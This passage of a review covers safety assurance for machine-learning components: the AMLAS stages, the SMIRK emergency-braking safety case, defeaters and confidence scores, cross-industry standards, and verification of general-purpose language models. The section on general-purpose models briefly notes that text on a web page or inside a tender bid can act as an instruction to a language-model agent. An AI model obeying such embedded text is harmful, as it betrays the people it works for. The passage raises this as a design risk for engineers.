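Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The stage 1 requirement, which does not mention machine learning, is that the component identify people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away. Stage 2 turns this into numerical requirements for a model, such as finding a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing features within five pixels, whatever the person's pose.

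In stage 3, the team collects data for development, the developers' own tests and independent verification. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to break the model. They hide these data from the developers, who might otherwise correct the model on those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The developers train and compare candidate models in stage 4 and record the reasons for their choices. In stage 5, each requirement needs at least one test or formal proof. In stage 6, engineers monitor whether the assumptions behind this work still hold. For example, a car whose detector needs daylight could return control to the driver when it gets too dark.

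The top claim from stage 1 splits into one about development and one about deployment. The development claim leads to the measurable requirements of stage 2, and each requirement becomes the top claim of a verification argument in stage 5. The data and learning arguments from stages 3 and 4 attach to this chain as confidence arguments. Stage 6 supports the deployment claim. The chain therefore runs from the hazards to results about the product, with evidence about the process attached wherever those results depend on it.

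AMLAS mentions some important claims without showing how to support them. It assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, leaving the safety case for the whole system to establish this. It also does not explain how to show that a test platform resembles the real one, or that the model used in a formal proof represents the trained network. Simulator errors and rounding errors can make these claims false. AMLAS is best suited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

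### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published the complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code and 185 gigabytes of data. They stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The braking system is designed for deliberately simple operating conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. A radar detects objects ahead. If it predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If the network finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject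 physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for a pedestrian who isn't there (a "ghost"), which can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The monitor guards against ghosts, so when it rejects an input, the car keeps going and the driver is responsible for braking. The bus, by contrast, stops when its monitor raises an alarm.

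One of Borg and colleagues' safety requirements was an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres. They took this figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from a tolerable accident rate, as Pai did for the taxiing aircraft. They then checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests.

The simulator had eight human figures and five plain shapes, and each appeared in only one of the three data sets. The human figures in the training set were a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. Engineers who had not worked on the model then verified it with figures of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids.

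The monitor is an autoencoder that rejects any image it reconstructs badly. The team first gave it whole images, but the background obscured the differences between objects, so they switched to the area around each detection. They also turned the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

These are the results on the verification data:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
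|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its monitor meets every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame runs, while the results use a limit of 3%. One of these numbers may be a slip, but the system meets only the 3% limit.

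The monitor also added 2,762 misses while removing 307 false positives, a ratio of about nine to one. All the new misses were of pedestrians within 50 metres. More worryingly, 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, so the monitor probably treated them as unfamiliar. The paper's log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's trouble at close range, but does not mention the missed construction worker.

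The false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of images. About half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids, or roughly 165 in the 5,880 images that contained no pedestrian, a rate of nearly 3%. The 0.21% figure is much lower because 96% of the images contained a pedestrian. Pedestrians are unlikely to make up that large a share of the objects a real car's radar picks up.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a plain shape. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian as soon as the radar predicted a collision, and never braked for a shape. In two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian, once at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement is only that the car start to brake. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of real use, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that SMIRK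 fails to brake in at most about 11% of cases.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have not systematically analysed how the case would carry over to a real car, and they excluded deliberate attacks. The simulated scenes contained only what someone had added, so they included very few kinds of object that the network had to ignore. All pedestrians had the same radar signature and all shapes shared another, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the paper largely conceals who contributed what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the paper.

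The case was large, with 34 documents, data sets and other items, even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road. Its openness is a strength because outsiders can find problems such as the one with the construction worker. A safety case that only the developer and the regulator can read gets much less of this scrutiny.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

People who are asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway.

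Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to this problem. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that ordinary assurance cases have served traditional systems well but have been "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It proposes actively searching for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and writing counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion.

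Defeaters come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Suppose SMIRK's case claimed that the monitor rejects ghosts and accepts people. The rejected images of the construction worker would rebut this claim. The tests used only plain shapes as ghosts, which would undercut the evidence for the claim, because real roads have deer, bins and plastic bags.

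According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must then defeat each defeater, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. For the construction worker, mitigation might mean retraining the monitor on people in work clothes. Accepting the doubt would mean telling whoever approves the system that it is more likely to ignore road workers than other people, which a regulator would probably reject.

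Assurance 2.0 also favours deductive steps, in which the sub-claims together guarantee the claim above them. This makes gaps easier to see. For example, "SMIRK passed its tests, so it is safe in its operating conditions" is a deduction only with an added premise, roughly that those conditions don't differ from the tests in any way that matters. The team would then have to defend that premise.

Defeaters do not remove the bias completely, since the same team may write them, dismiss them and decide when to stop looking. The method probably works best when an outsider looks for the defeaters.

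### Numbers for confidence

If assessors attach a probability to each claim and calculate their confidence in the whole case, their doubts add up, as they did in the argument from a proved property to a safe system. An assessor who is 95% confident in each of ten necessary claims, and doesn't know how their errors are related, can claim only 50% confidence in the whole case.

Other scores are not probabilities. "Baconian" confidence, one of several methods that Abeywickrama and colleagues mention, counts how many of the listed doubts an assessor has eliminated. If the assessor eliminates three of four doubts, the score is three out of four. Splitting one of the eliminated doubts into three would raise the score to five out of six, even though the system has not changed.

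Even a confidence score that follows the rules of probability needs calibrating. If assessors say they are 95% sure of each of many claims, about 95% of those claims should be true. Assessors can check this for claims about image accuracy, but hardly ever for claims about rare accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their argument that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. That seems right, but somebody still has to decide whether to deploy the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for that decision.

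### Whether safety cases make systems safer

The evidence that assurance cases improve safety is weak. The manifesto's statement that they have served traditional systems well is based on experience, not a controlled comparison. Industries that use them also have inspectors, redundant equipment and long experience, so their accident records don't show how much the cases contributed. Borg and colleagues evaluated their assurance case for SMIRK through workshops and peer review, which can find mistakes but cannot show that the case made SMIRK safer.

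A direct comparison would be slow. Even if safety cases halved the accident rate, researchers would need to observe about 70 accidents, across equal amounts of use with and without cases, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could get a result much sooner by planting faults in some cases and counting how many the reviewers find, as mutation testing does with software. This would at least test whether reviewers can tell a good argument from a bad one.

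The best reply to this criticism is the more modest claim that somebody has to decide whether to put a system into service, and a written argument lets other people check the reasons. The argument helps only if people do check it. SMIRK supports this reply, since its published case made it possible to find the mismatch between 1% and 3%.

### Cases that change during operation

A traditional safety case changes little between design changes or rounds of certification. Safety cases for learned systems may need updates more often. Lee and colleagues note that a company may depend on a model from another supplier, who can change it without notice. The safety case then no longer matches the system in use.

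Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking the claims in a case to two kinds of runtime monitor, but have not yet built these links. One kind checks an assumption, such as a limit on sensor error. The other tracks a confidence score and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) expresses the safety argument for an object detector in a formal language so that a program can calculate confidence from operational data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

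*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses a form of reasoning that separates disbelief from a lack of evidence. In the standard version of Subjective Logic, *r* successes and *s* failures give

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives an estimated probability of success, (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). With no failures, this reduces to the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for the track record of a development method.

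This kind of score can react too slowly. After 98 successes and no failures, it is 0.99, and five failures in a row bring it below 0.95. After 998 successes, it takes 52 failures in a row. If the bus ran well all summer and then encountered fog, it could fail dozens of times before the claim reopened. Engineers can give old evidence less weight, but they have to choose how quickly to reduce that weight. Monitoring the assumption directly is safer where possible, because a visibility sensor could reopen the claim on the first foggy morning, before any failure.

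### Driving models that take instructions, and machine-drafted cases

Some newer driving systems combine vision and language in one model, so that a passenger can tell the car what to do. This creates a new hazard, because a passenger might say "reverse" while somebody is standing behind the car. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote two argument templates for such systems, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They tried the templates on SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, and considered nine situations, including crossing a junction, overtaking and reversing.

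Both templates are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. But Yu and colleagues justify the second partly on the grounds that the car should reach its destination without too many penalty points, which concerns the simulator's scoring more than safety. The nine situations classify what the car is doing, not what the passenger says. An argument that covers all nine may still miss an unusual wording, an ambiguous request or an instruction that becomes dangerous a second after the car accepts it.

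Safety cases take a lot of work to write. Yu and colleagues cite several projects that use language models to draft them or to suggest defeaters, but do not report the projects' error rates. The most useful figure would be how often a draft cites evidence that does not support its claim. If 1% of the links between claims and evidence are wrong, a case with 100 independent links has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 checked links without an error.

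Language models therefore seem safer as critics than as authors. A mistaken defeater takes up some of a reviewer's time, but a convincing argument built on the wrong evidence could hide a hazard. Models can help find defeaters even if they miss many, provided nobody takes a short list as a sign of safety.

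## General methods and the safety engineering of particular industries

An assurance case goes to a reviewer who can reject it. For an airliner the reviewer is an aviation authority, for a medical device a health regulator, and for a car often the manufacturer's own safety assessors. Each reviewer follows the rules of one industry, but methods such as the 3/*n* rule and conformal prediction are not specific to any industry. Engineers disagree about how much of the work on learned components each industry has to do for itself.

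One side starts from hazards, which depend on the whole system and on who can intervene. On this view, a learned component can be judged safe only for a particular use, so no general standard can establish that a product is safe. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) call safety "a systems issue, rather than a component specific issue".

The case for general methods starts from difficulties that industries share. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, lists several, including the lack of a specification in advance, the limits of test coverage, and drift after deployment. *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), a set of slides by the secretary of an industrial-automation committee, adds that engineers often cannot patch one faulty part of a learned system and may have to retrain the model. If every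 industry works on these problems separately, they will repeat the same work and may end up with incompatible rules, which would be costly for a company that sells one sensor to both car makers and factories.

Both starting points seem right, and they are compatible. The open question is where the general work has to stop.

### One network in a car, an aircraft and a clinic

Suppose developers train one network design on three sets of images. One version marks pedestrians for a car, another marks the runway for a landing aircraft, and a third marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. The developers can use the same training software, label checks and stress tests for all three, and the same checks that the network on the device matches the one they tested. The rest differs:

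| | Car | Aircraft | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The manufacturer, using the industry's method, within the limits of vehicle law | The aviation authority, which publishes limits per flight hour | The medical regulator, which weighs harm against benefit to patients |
| Fallback | The driver, or an automatic stop | The pilot breaks off the approach and climbs away | A radiologist who reads the same image |
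| Usual evidence | Hazard analysis, simulated scenes, track tests and road miles | Evidence for a fixed list of objectives, complete before the aircraft enters service | A study that compares the results with confirmed diagnoses |

For cars, ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. A table converts the ratings into a level from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For example, a failure to detect a pedestrian in town could receive the highest ratings for severity and frequency. The level would then be D if the driver could do nothing about it but B if almost any driver could still brake in time, even if the network and its error rate were the same.

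In aircraft, the reliability required of a neural network also depends on how it is used. Aviation authorities allow about one failure per billion flight hours if the failure would destroy the aircraft, and about one per 1,000 if its effect would be minor. If the network only outlines the runway on a display, and the pilot can compare the outline with the view outside, a wrong outline may be a minor failure. If the network guides an automatic landing in fog, the strictest limit may apply.

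In the clinic, suppose that the network misses 1% of tumours and a radiologist misses 10%. If the radiologist reads every image, and the hospital follows up anything that either of them marks, both miss the same tumour in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. (This is optimistic, because it treats their errors as independent.) But the hospital might save time by showing the radiologist only the images that the network has marked. The share of missed tumours is then

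$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 10.9\%$$

which is slightly worse than having no network at all.

These examples support the first side's premise but don't quite support separate rules for each industry. The two hospital arrangements differ by a factor of about 100, yet both could exist in the same building. The network's role in a particular system is what matters, and the industry is only a rough guide to that role.

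Industries decide how much risk to accept, which general methods cannot determine. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, and their list of abbreviations includes two competing rules from the railways. Under the French rule, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The German rule, MEM, starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a technical system to add at most 5% to it, or one death a year per 100,000 people.

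The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driving 10,000 miles a year carried a risk of roughly 11 in 100,000. A self-driving car with the same death rate would satisfy the French rule but have about 11 times the risk that the German limit allows. More testing would measure the car's risk more precisely, but the choice of rule does not depend on that measurement.

### Cars

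A review that Borg and colleagues submitted in 2018 found that ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard, fits neural networks poorly. They held six workshops with Swedish vehicle makers and suppliers, reviewed 64 papers, and surveyed 49 practitioners, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. The standard calls for software inspections and structural code coverage, neither of which reveals much about what a network has learned. Workshop participants could not agree on whether a network counts as a "software unit" under the standard.

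Participants also asked whether engineers could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, because ISO 26262 has numerical targets for those, the strictest of which is 10⁻⁸ per hour. A detector that examines ten images a second sees 36,000 an hour, so at 99.99% accuracy it makes 3.6 errors an hour, or 360 million times the target. This comparison is too harsh because most of these errors would be harmless. The analogy also fails because a worn-out chip fails at a random moment, while a network that misses one person in a wheelchair will probably miss the next one too, as will copies of it in other cars.

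Only 10 of the 49 practitioners thought their organisations were well prepared. Researchers mostly proposed formal methods, control theory and probabilistic methods in their papers, but practitioners rated simulated test cases as the most promising and probabilistic methods as the least. Borg and colleagues recruited respondents through their own network and online groups, so the survey is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The low rating for probabilistic methods is still worrying, because engineers need statistics to estimate how often a system fails outside the simulator.

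The review recommended writing new standards rather than patching ISO 26262. It also favoured a "safety cage", a simplex-style design whose monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs. This design suits ISO 26262 because a manufacturer could build the simple cage to a strict level and the network under ordinary quality management. Borg and colleagues believed that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were ready for this use. Borg later built SMIRK with other colleagues, and its monitor often rejected the construction worker, which is evidence against that belief.

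ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a detector can miss a pedestrian when every part works as designed. A newer standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers such hazards, which come from gaps in the specification or limits in performance. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and aims to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. For the driverless bus, fog was an unknown hazard until the first foggy morning. It then became a known hazard, which the engineers could test for or exclude. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, points to an annex of the standard on the implications for machine learning.

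ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for learned components, the life cycle of their data, testing, monitoring in use and the assurance argument, and manufacturers use it alongside the other two standards. ("PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO has to convert or withdraw after some years.) The industry therefore took about half of the review's advice, since it wrote new documents but kept ISO 26262 as their basis. Most of what ISO/PAS 8800 adds would also make sense for trains or cranes.

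### Aviation

Aviation started with the strictest software rules. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software since 2011, requires developers to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements, because code that no requirement explains may do something nobody intended. It sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 71 for software whose failure would be catastrophic.

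A trained network breaks this chain at the weights. EASA, the European regulator, responded with learning assurance, which extends the chain through the data and the training. Developers derive data requirements from the system's requirements and its operational design domain. They must then show that the data meet those requirements, that the training worked, that the model performs well on new data, and that the version on the aircraft keeps the properties of the trained model. This puts checks where mistakes are likely to arise, but the link from data to behaviour remains looser than the link from a requirement to a line of code.

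Formal methods can strengthen that link in favourable cases. In a 2023 study, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing from sensor readings. They looked at local robustness and monotonicity, two kinds of property that general verifiers can handle. Monotonicity requires, for example, that the estimated life not go up when the signs of wear increase. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs have clear physical meanings, unlike the pixels from a runway camera, so the study provides little evidence about whether the method would work on camera images.

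The industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is not finished. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing it with its American counterpart, SAE. The working group's page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Several companion documents are due in June 2027, including one on gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning. In 2023 Mariani listed the American version as AS6983, a "process standard". The ARP prefix that replaced AS stands for "aerospace recommended practice", which sounds less binding.

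The standard is mainly about networks with frozen weights, which normally give the same answer to the same input on the same device with the same settings. EUROCAE's page also describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, which is misleading for these networks. The difficulty is that nobody can say what the answer will be without running the network.

EASA is writing binding rules in parallel. EASA says its first proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It contains general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace had reported that EASA planned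 it for 2026.

So the domain-specific requirements reported in September are still only planned, and no one can follow them yet. The plan is relevant to the wider dispute because EASA faces the same question within a single industry. Airports and cockpits are different settings, and the agency has chosen to write the common requirements first.

### Medicine

Medical regulators were already used to judging products by statistics. By the 3/*n* rule, a network that marks all of 300 confirmed tumours misses at most 1%, which may well be good enough for a device that helps a radiologist who misses 10%. A study of that size would be almost worthless for showing that a system meets an aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours.

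Changes to a device were a harder problem for medicine, because regulators approve a particular version. A 2022 US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan. According to guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for the X-ray network might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, but extending a device for adults to children would normally need a new application.

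Such plans need labels from real use, which medicine has and other industries often lack. A biopsy or a later scan usually shows whether a patient had a tumour. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, nobody may ever notice the error.

### Documents for every industry

TR 5469, an ISO/IEC report from January 2024, is the main attempt to address learned components in safety systems across industries. According to ISO/IEC, established functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report classifies AI by its role. At usage level A1, AI can make decisions within a safety function. At A2, it is part of the safety system but makes no such decisions, for example if it only runs diagnostics. Level B is for AI that engineers use during development, C is for AI that affects the safety function indirectly, and D is for AI that engineers have isolated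 so that it cannot affect the safety function. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes would be A1, and a route planner with no access to the brakes could be D.

The report combines this with three classes of technology. In Class I, developers can meet existing standards. In Class II, they cannot, but other known methods can fill the gap. In Class III, no such methods are known. This combination seems more useful than a division by industry because it would distinguish the hospital's two arrangements if the network's role in each were described carefully.

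However, the report's general approach has limits. It describes the properties of a safety system as "ideally generic and application independent", but leaves developers to select them case by case, because data and specifications vary. The report is also purely informative and sets no requirements. It covers only protective functions, so it has no method for using AI in warnings and instructions to users, or for making a machine inherently safe, which functional-safety engineers regard as the best way to reduce risk.

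Peter Ladkin, who leads a group on formal methods in the functional-safety committee, had a more basic objection. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) recalled arguing that the authors had "got the wrong end of the stick". He pointed to a finding that reordering the training data can produce networks that behave differently. This is a good reason to distrust any standard that relies mostly on checks of the data and the training process, but it applies equally to a standard for cars and a general one.

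Andrew recalls in *Current Affairs in Standardisation*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, that Britain asked the road-vehicle committee to delay ISO/PAS 8800 for a year so that the general report, TR 5469, could come out first. The committee refused, although it used drafts of the report, as did a committee on health informatics. TR 5469 still came out first, by about eleven months.

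A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will turn the guidance into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all types of AI unless stated otherwise. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, specifies that developers should use the series together with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it will not replace them. Kindermann (2025), who manages functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that the series aims to bring habits such as requirements management and configuration management to AI developers. He also expects that engineers may one day have to defend a decision not to use AI if AI would have prevented an accident.

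None of the three parts seems finished. ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on a committee draft of part 3 in April 2026, and Belliardi listed all three as in progress in May. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a consultancy, was still teaching from a draft at the end of June.

The EU's AI Act is a law and is broader still, covering far more than safety functions. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it does not specify what error rate is appropriate. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to National Law Review, stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit checks, now have until 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new date for systems inside products as 2 August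 2028.

The Act applies to the three image networks in different ways. The version in the clinic is part of a medical device, so the duties apply to it directly. For cars and aircraft, the Act requires EU rule-makers to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries, as EASA is now doing. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, records that the 2026 amendment also changed the regulations on aviation safety and machinery.

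| Document | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Published; the second edition dates from 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles without a malfunction | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a provisional document |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | In use since 2011 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aviation | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
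| EASA's AI rules | AI in European aviation | First proposal under review in September; a second to follow |
| FDA change control plans | Planned changes to medical devices | In use; final guidance from December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Published in January 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements on the same subject | Still in draft in mid-2026 |
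| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Most industries | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What has travelled between industries

Of the 64 papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly about neural networks in flight controllers, and 25 between 2013 and 2016, mostly about cars. These counts show that aviation met the problem first. Borg and colleagues urged car makers to learn from the earlier work, but the counts don't show whether car makers did.

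The evidence for other transfers is better. ACAS Xu moved from aviation into general research, where it became a standard benchmark for verifiers. The operational design domain moved from cars into aviation, where EASA's learning assurance depends on it. Fateh Kaakai, who wrote about adapting the concept to aircraft, also co-chairs the group behind ED-324. Assurance cases have spread more widely, and the AMLAS method was not written for a particular industry.

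*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison of 11 case studies, including an arm that grasps space debris, a drone that inspects mines, a robot for nuclear sites and a system that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients. According to its tables, eight of the projects used simulation and four checked requirements while the system was running. The debris project and a warehouse project used the same monitoring tool, the first to check how an arm grasped its target and the second to check a robot's distance from a person.

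This is good evidence that simulation and runtime monitoring work across industries. It is much weaker evidence about learned components, since machine learning was "not central" in eight of the 11 cases and only one, a project on an underwater vehicle, used neural-network verification. The participants also chose the case studies themselves and scored each system on scales from 0 to 5, which they admit are subjective. Every system scored 4 or 5 for risk, but regulation scores ranged from 1 to 5.

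Fallbacks have mostly not transferred from one industry to another. After a failure, the mine drone has to retrace its route and land without satellite navigation, in a place where a crash could start a fire. The nuclear robot needs a safety system that is physically separate from its controls. The hospital system leaves the decision to a clinician, and Ryan describes a similar arrangement for a cockpit assistant whose maker says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Leaving the decision to a person is the easiest fallback for designers to copy, but it protects people only if that person has the time and information to disagree with the system. A clinician with ten minutes can do this more easily than a pilot with ten seconds.

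Data can be hard to reuse even within one industry. Participants in the Swedish workshops asked how far a truck maker could reuse images from a car, since a truck's camera sits higher. Test results from a simulator also do not always hold for the machine it represents. In the debris project, the limits of the physical hardware caused problems for requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

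Differences in terminology between industries also cause trouble. In the car industry, a Level 3 system can drive itself but may ask the driver to take over. In aviation, EASA's Level 3 means advanced automation, which may operate with no human present. An engineer who assumed the two were equivalent could wrongly count on a human to take over.

Approvals may be the hardest thing to transfer between industries. ISO 26262 is an adaptation of the general standard IEC 61508, but Belliardi lists a planned new part of IEC 61508 on how to treat hardware and software developed to ISO 26262. If conventional components need a separate document to move between two such closely related standards, a learned component approved for a car is unlikely to be accepted automatically in a factory.

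Farrell and colleagues estimate that reusable patterns for assurance cases are 10 to 20 years away, and that broad regulatory acceptance will take more than 20. The first estimate looks too pessimistic, since AMLAS has offered such patterns since 2021 and SMIRK's developers have already used them. The second is harder to judge because it depends on whether each regulator will accept evidence that engineers gathered under rules set by others.

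## Verification and validation of general-purpose models

A regulator can assess how well a pedestrian detector, a runway finder or an X-ray network performs its one task. A single general-purpose model, such as the language model behind Claude or ChatGPT, may be used to draft contracts, repair programs and answer questions about chest pain. Companies also use these models as agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a web browser, often without a person approving each step.

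Nobody can validate a model without a particular intended use. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many capabilities of general-purpose models after training instead of defining them beforehand. Developers can still validate such a model for a named use. They can also make a claim about a specific harm, for example that the model gives no significant help to someone building a biological weapon, whatever else people do with it. Safety arguments for frontier models, the most capable models, often take this form.

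A general-purpose model has an operational profile, which is the mix of requests people send it, and the developer can record it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way to predict a new model's behaviour by simulating its deployment. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), the work involved about 1.3 million conversations, and the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate of a behaviour is one in 10,000 messages, a typical prediction would be about one in 15,000 or one in 6,700. The method could not estimate rates below about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service with a billion messages a day would produce 5,000 cases a day. The profile also changes whenever the developer adds a tool, and attackers deliberately choose requests that cause failures.

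Some tasks have an oracle, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a proof. No similar oracle can determine whether an essay is fair or a business plan is wise. Lee and colleagues note that in such cases evaluators often compare the model with people or older systems that nobody certified, which supports only a claim such as "no worse than before". Metamorphic testing still works for tasks without an oracle.

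The component boundary is probably the hardest to recover. The F-15's pre-trained network took in a fixed list of numbers and returned another. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so a sentence on a web page can act as an instruction. The effect of that instruction depends on the agent's tools, which differ between customers. Formal proof does not solve this problem, because verifiers can handle only tiny changes to a language model's input, and "guaranteed safe AI" would need a world model that nobody has for open-ended work.

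### An agent with a fixed job

Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. Suppose such a system is an agent whose only task is to score bids for office cleaning against published criteria and draft a report for an official. It can read the bids and write to one folder, but it cannot access the web, send messages or approve payments.

| | What the restrictions restore | What remains open |
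|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Scoring bids against published criteria | Officials may start to treat the draft as the decision |
| Operational profile | Past tenders show what bids look like | Bidders may write differently once they know that a model reads their bids |
| Oracle | Past panels' scores; swapping bidders' names must not change a score | Panels disagree with each other |
| Component boundary | Ordinary code enforces the permissions | A bid may contain text that acts as an instruction |

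The permissions have the best support, because engineers can verify by conventional methods that the agent's account cannot approve a payment. This remains true whatever text the model produces, and even if the model is replaced. The reasoning is the same as for the safety bag.

The evidence about the scores is weaker. Suppose two human panels would choose the same winner in 85% of tenders, and the agent chose the same winner as the panel in 83 of 100 past tenders. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's agreement rate runs from about 74% to 89%, so the agent may agree with the panel slightly more often than a second panel would, or clearly less often. Agreement also does not show that the panel or the agent is right, since both may favour bids with polished prose.

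### Error bars and contamination

Before any of this, the government has to choose a model, and it will probably look at benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If its *n* questions are an independent random sample from a larger pool, and the model answers a share *p* correctly, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% range is about two standard errors on either side. A model that gets 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a range of about ±2.5 points.

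Questions are often related, however. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. For groups of *m* questions, with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the corrected formula is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)}$$

With 100 passages, ten questions on each and ρ = 0.5, the range widens to ±5.8 points. The 1,000 questions then carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. (Consecutive video frames caused the same problem for failure rates.)

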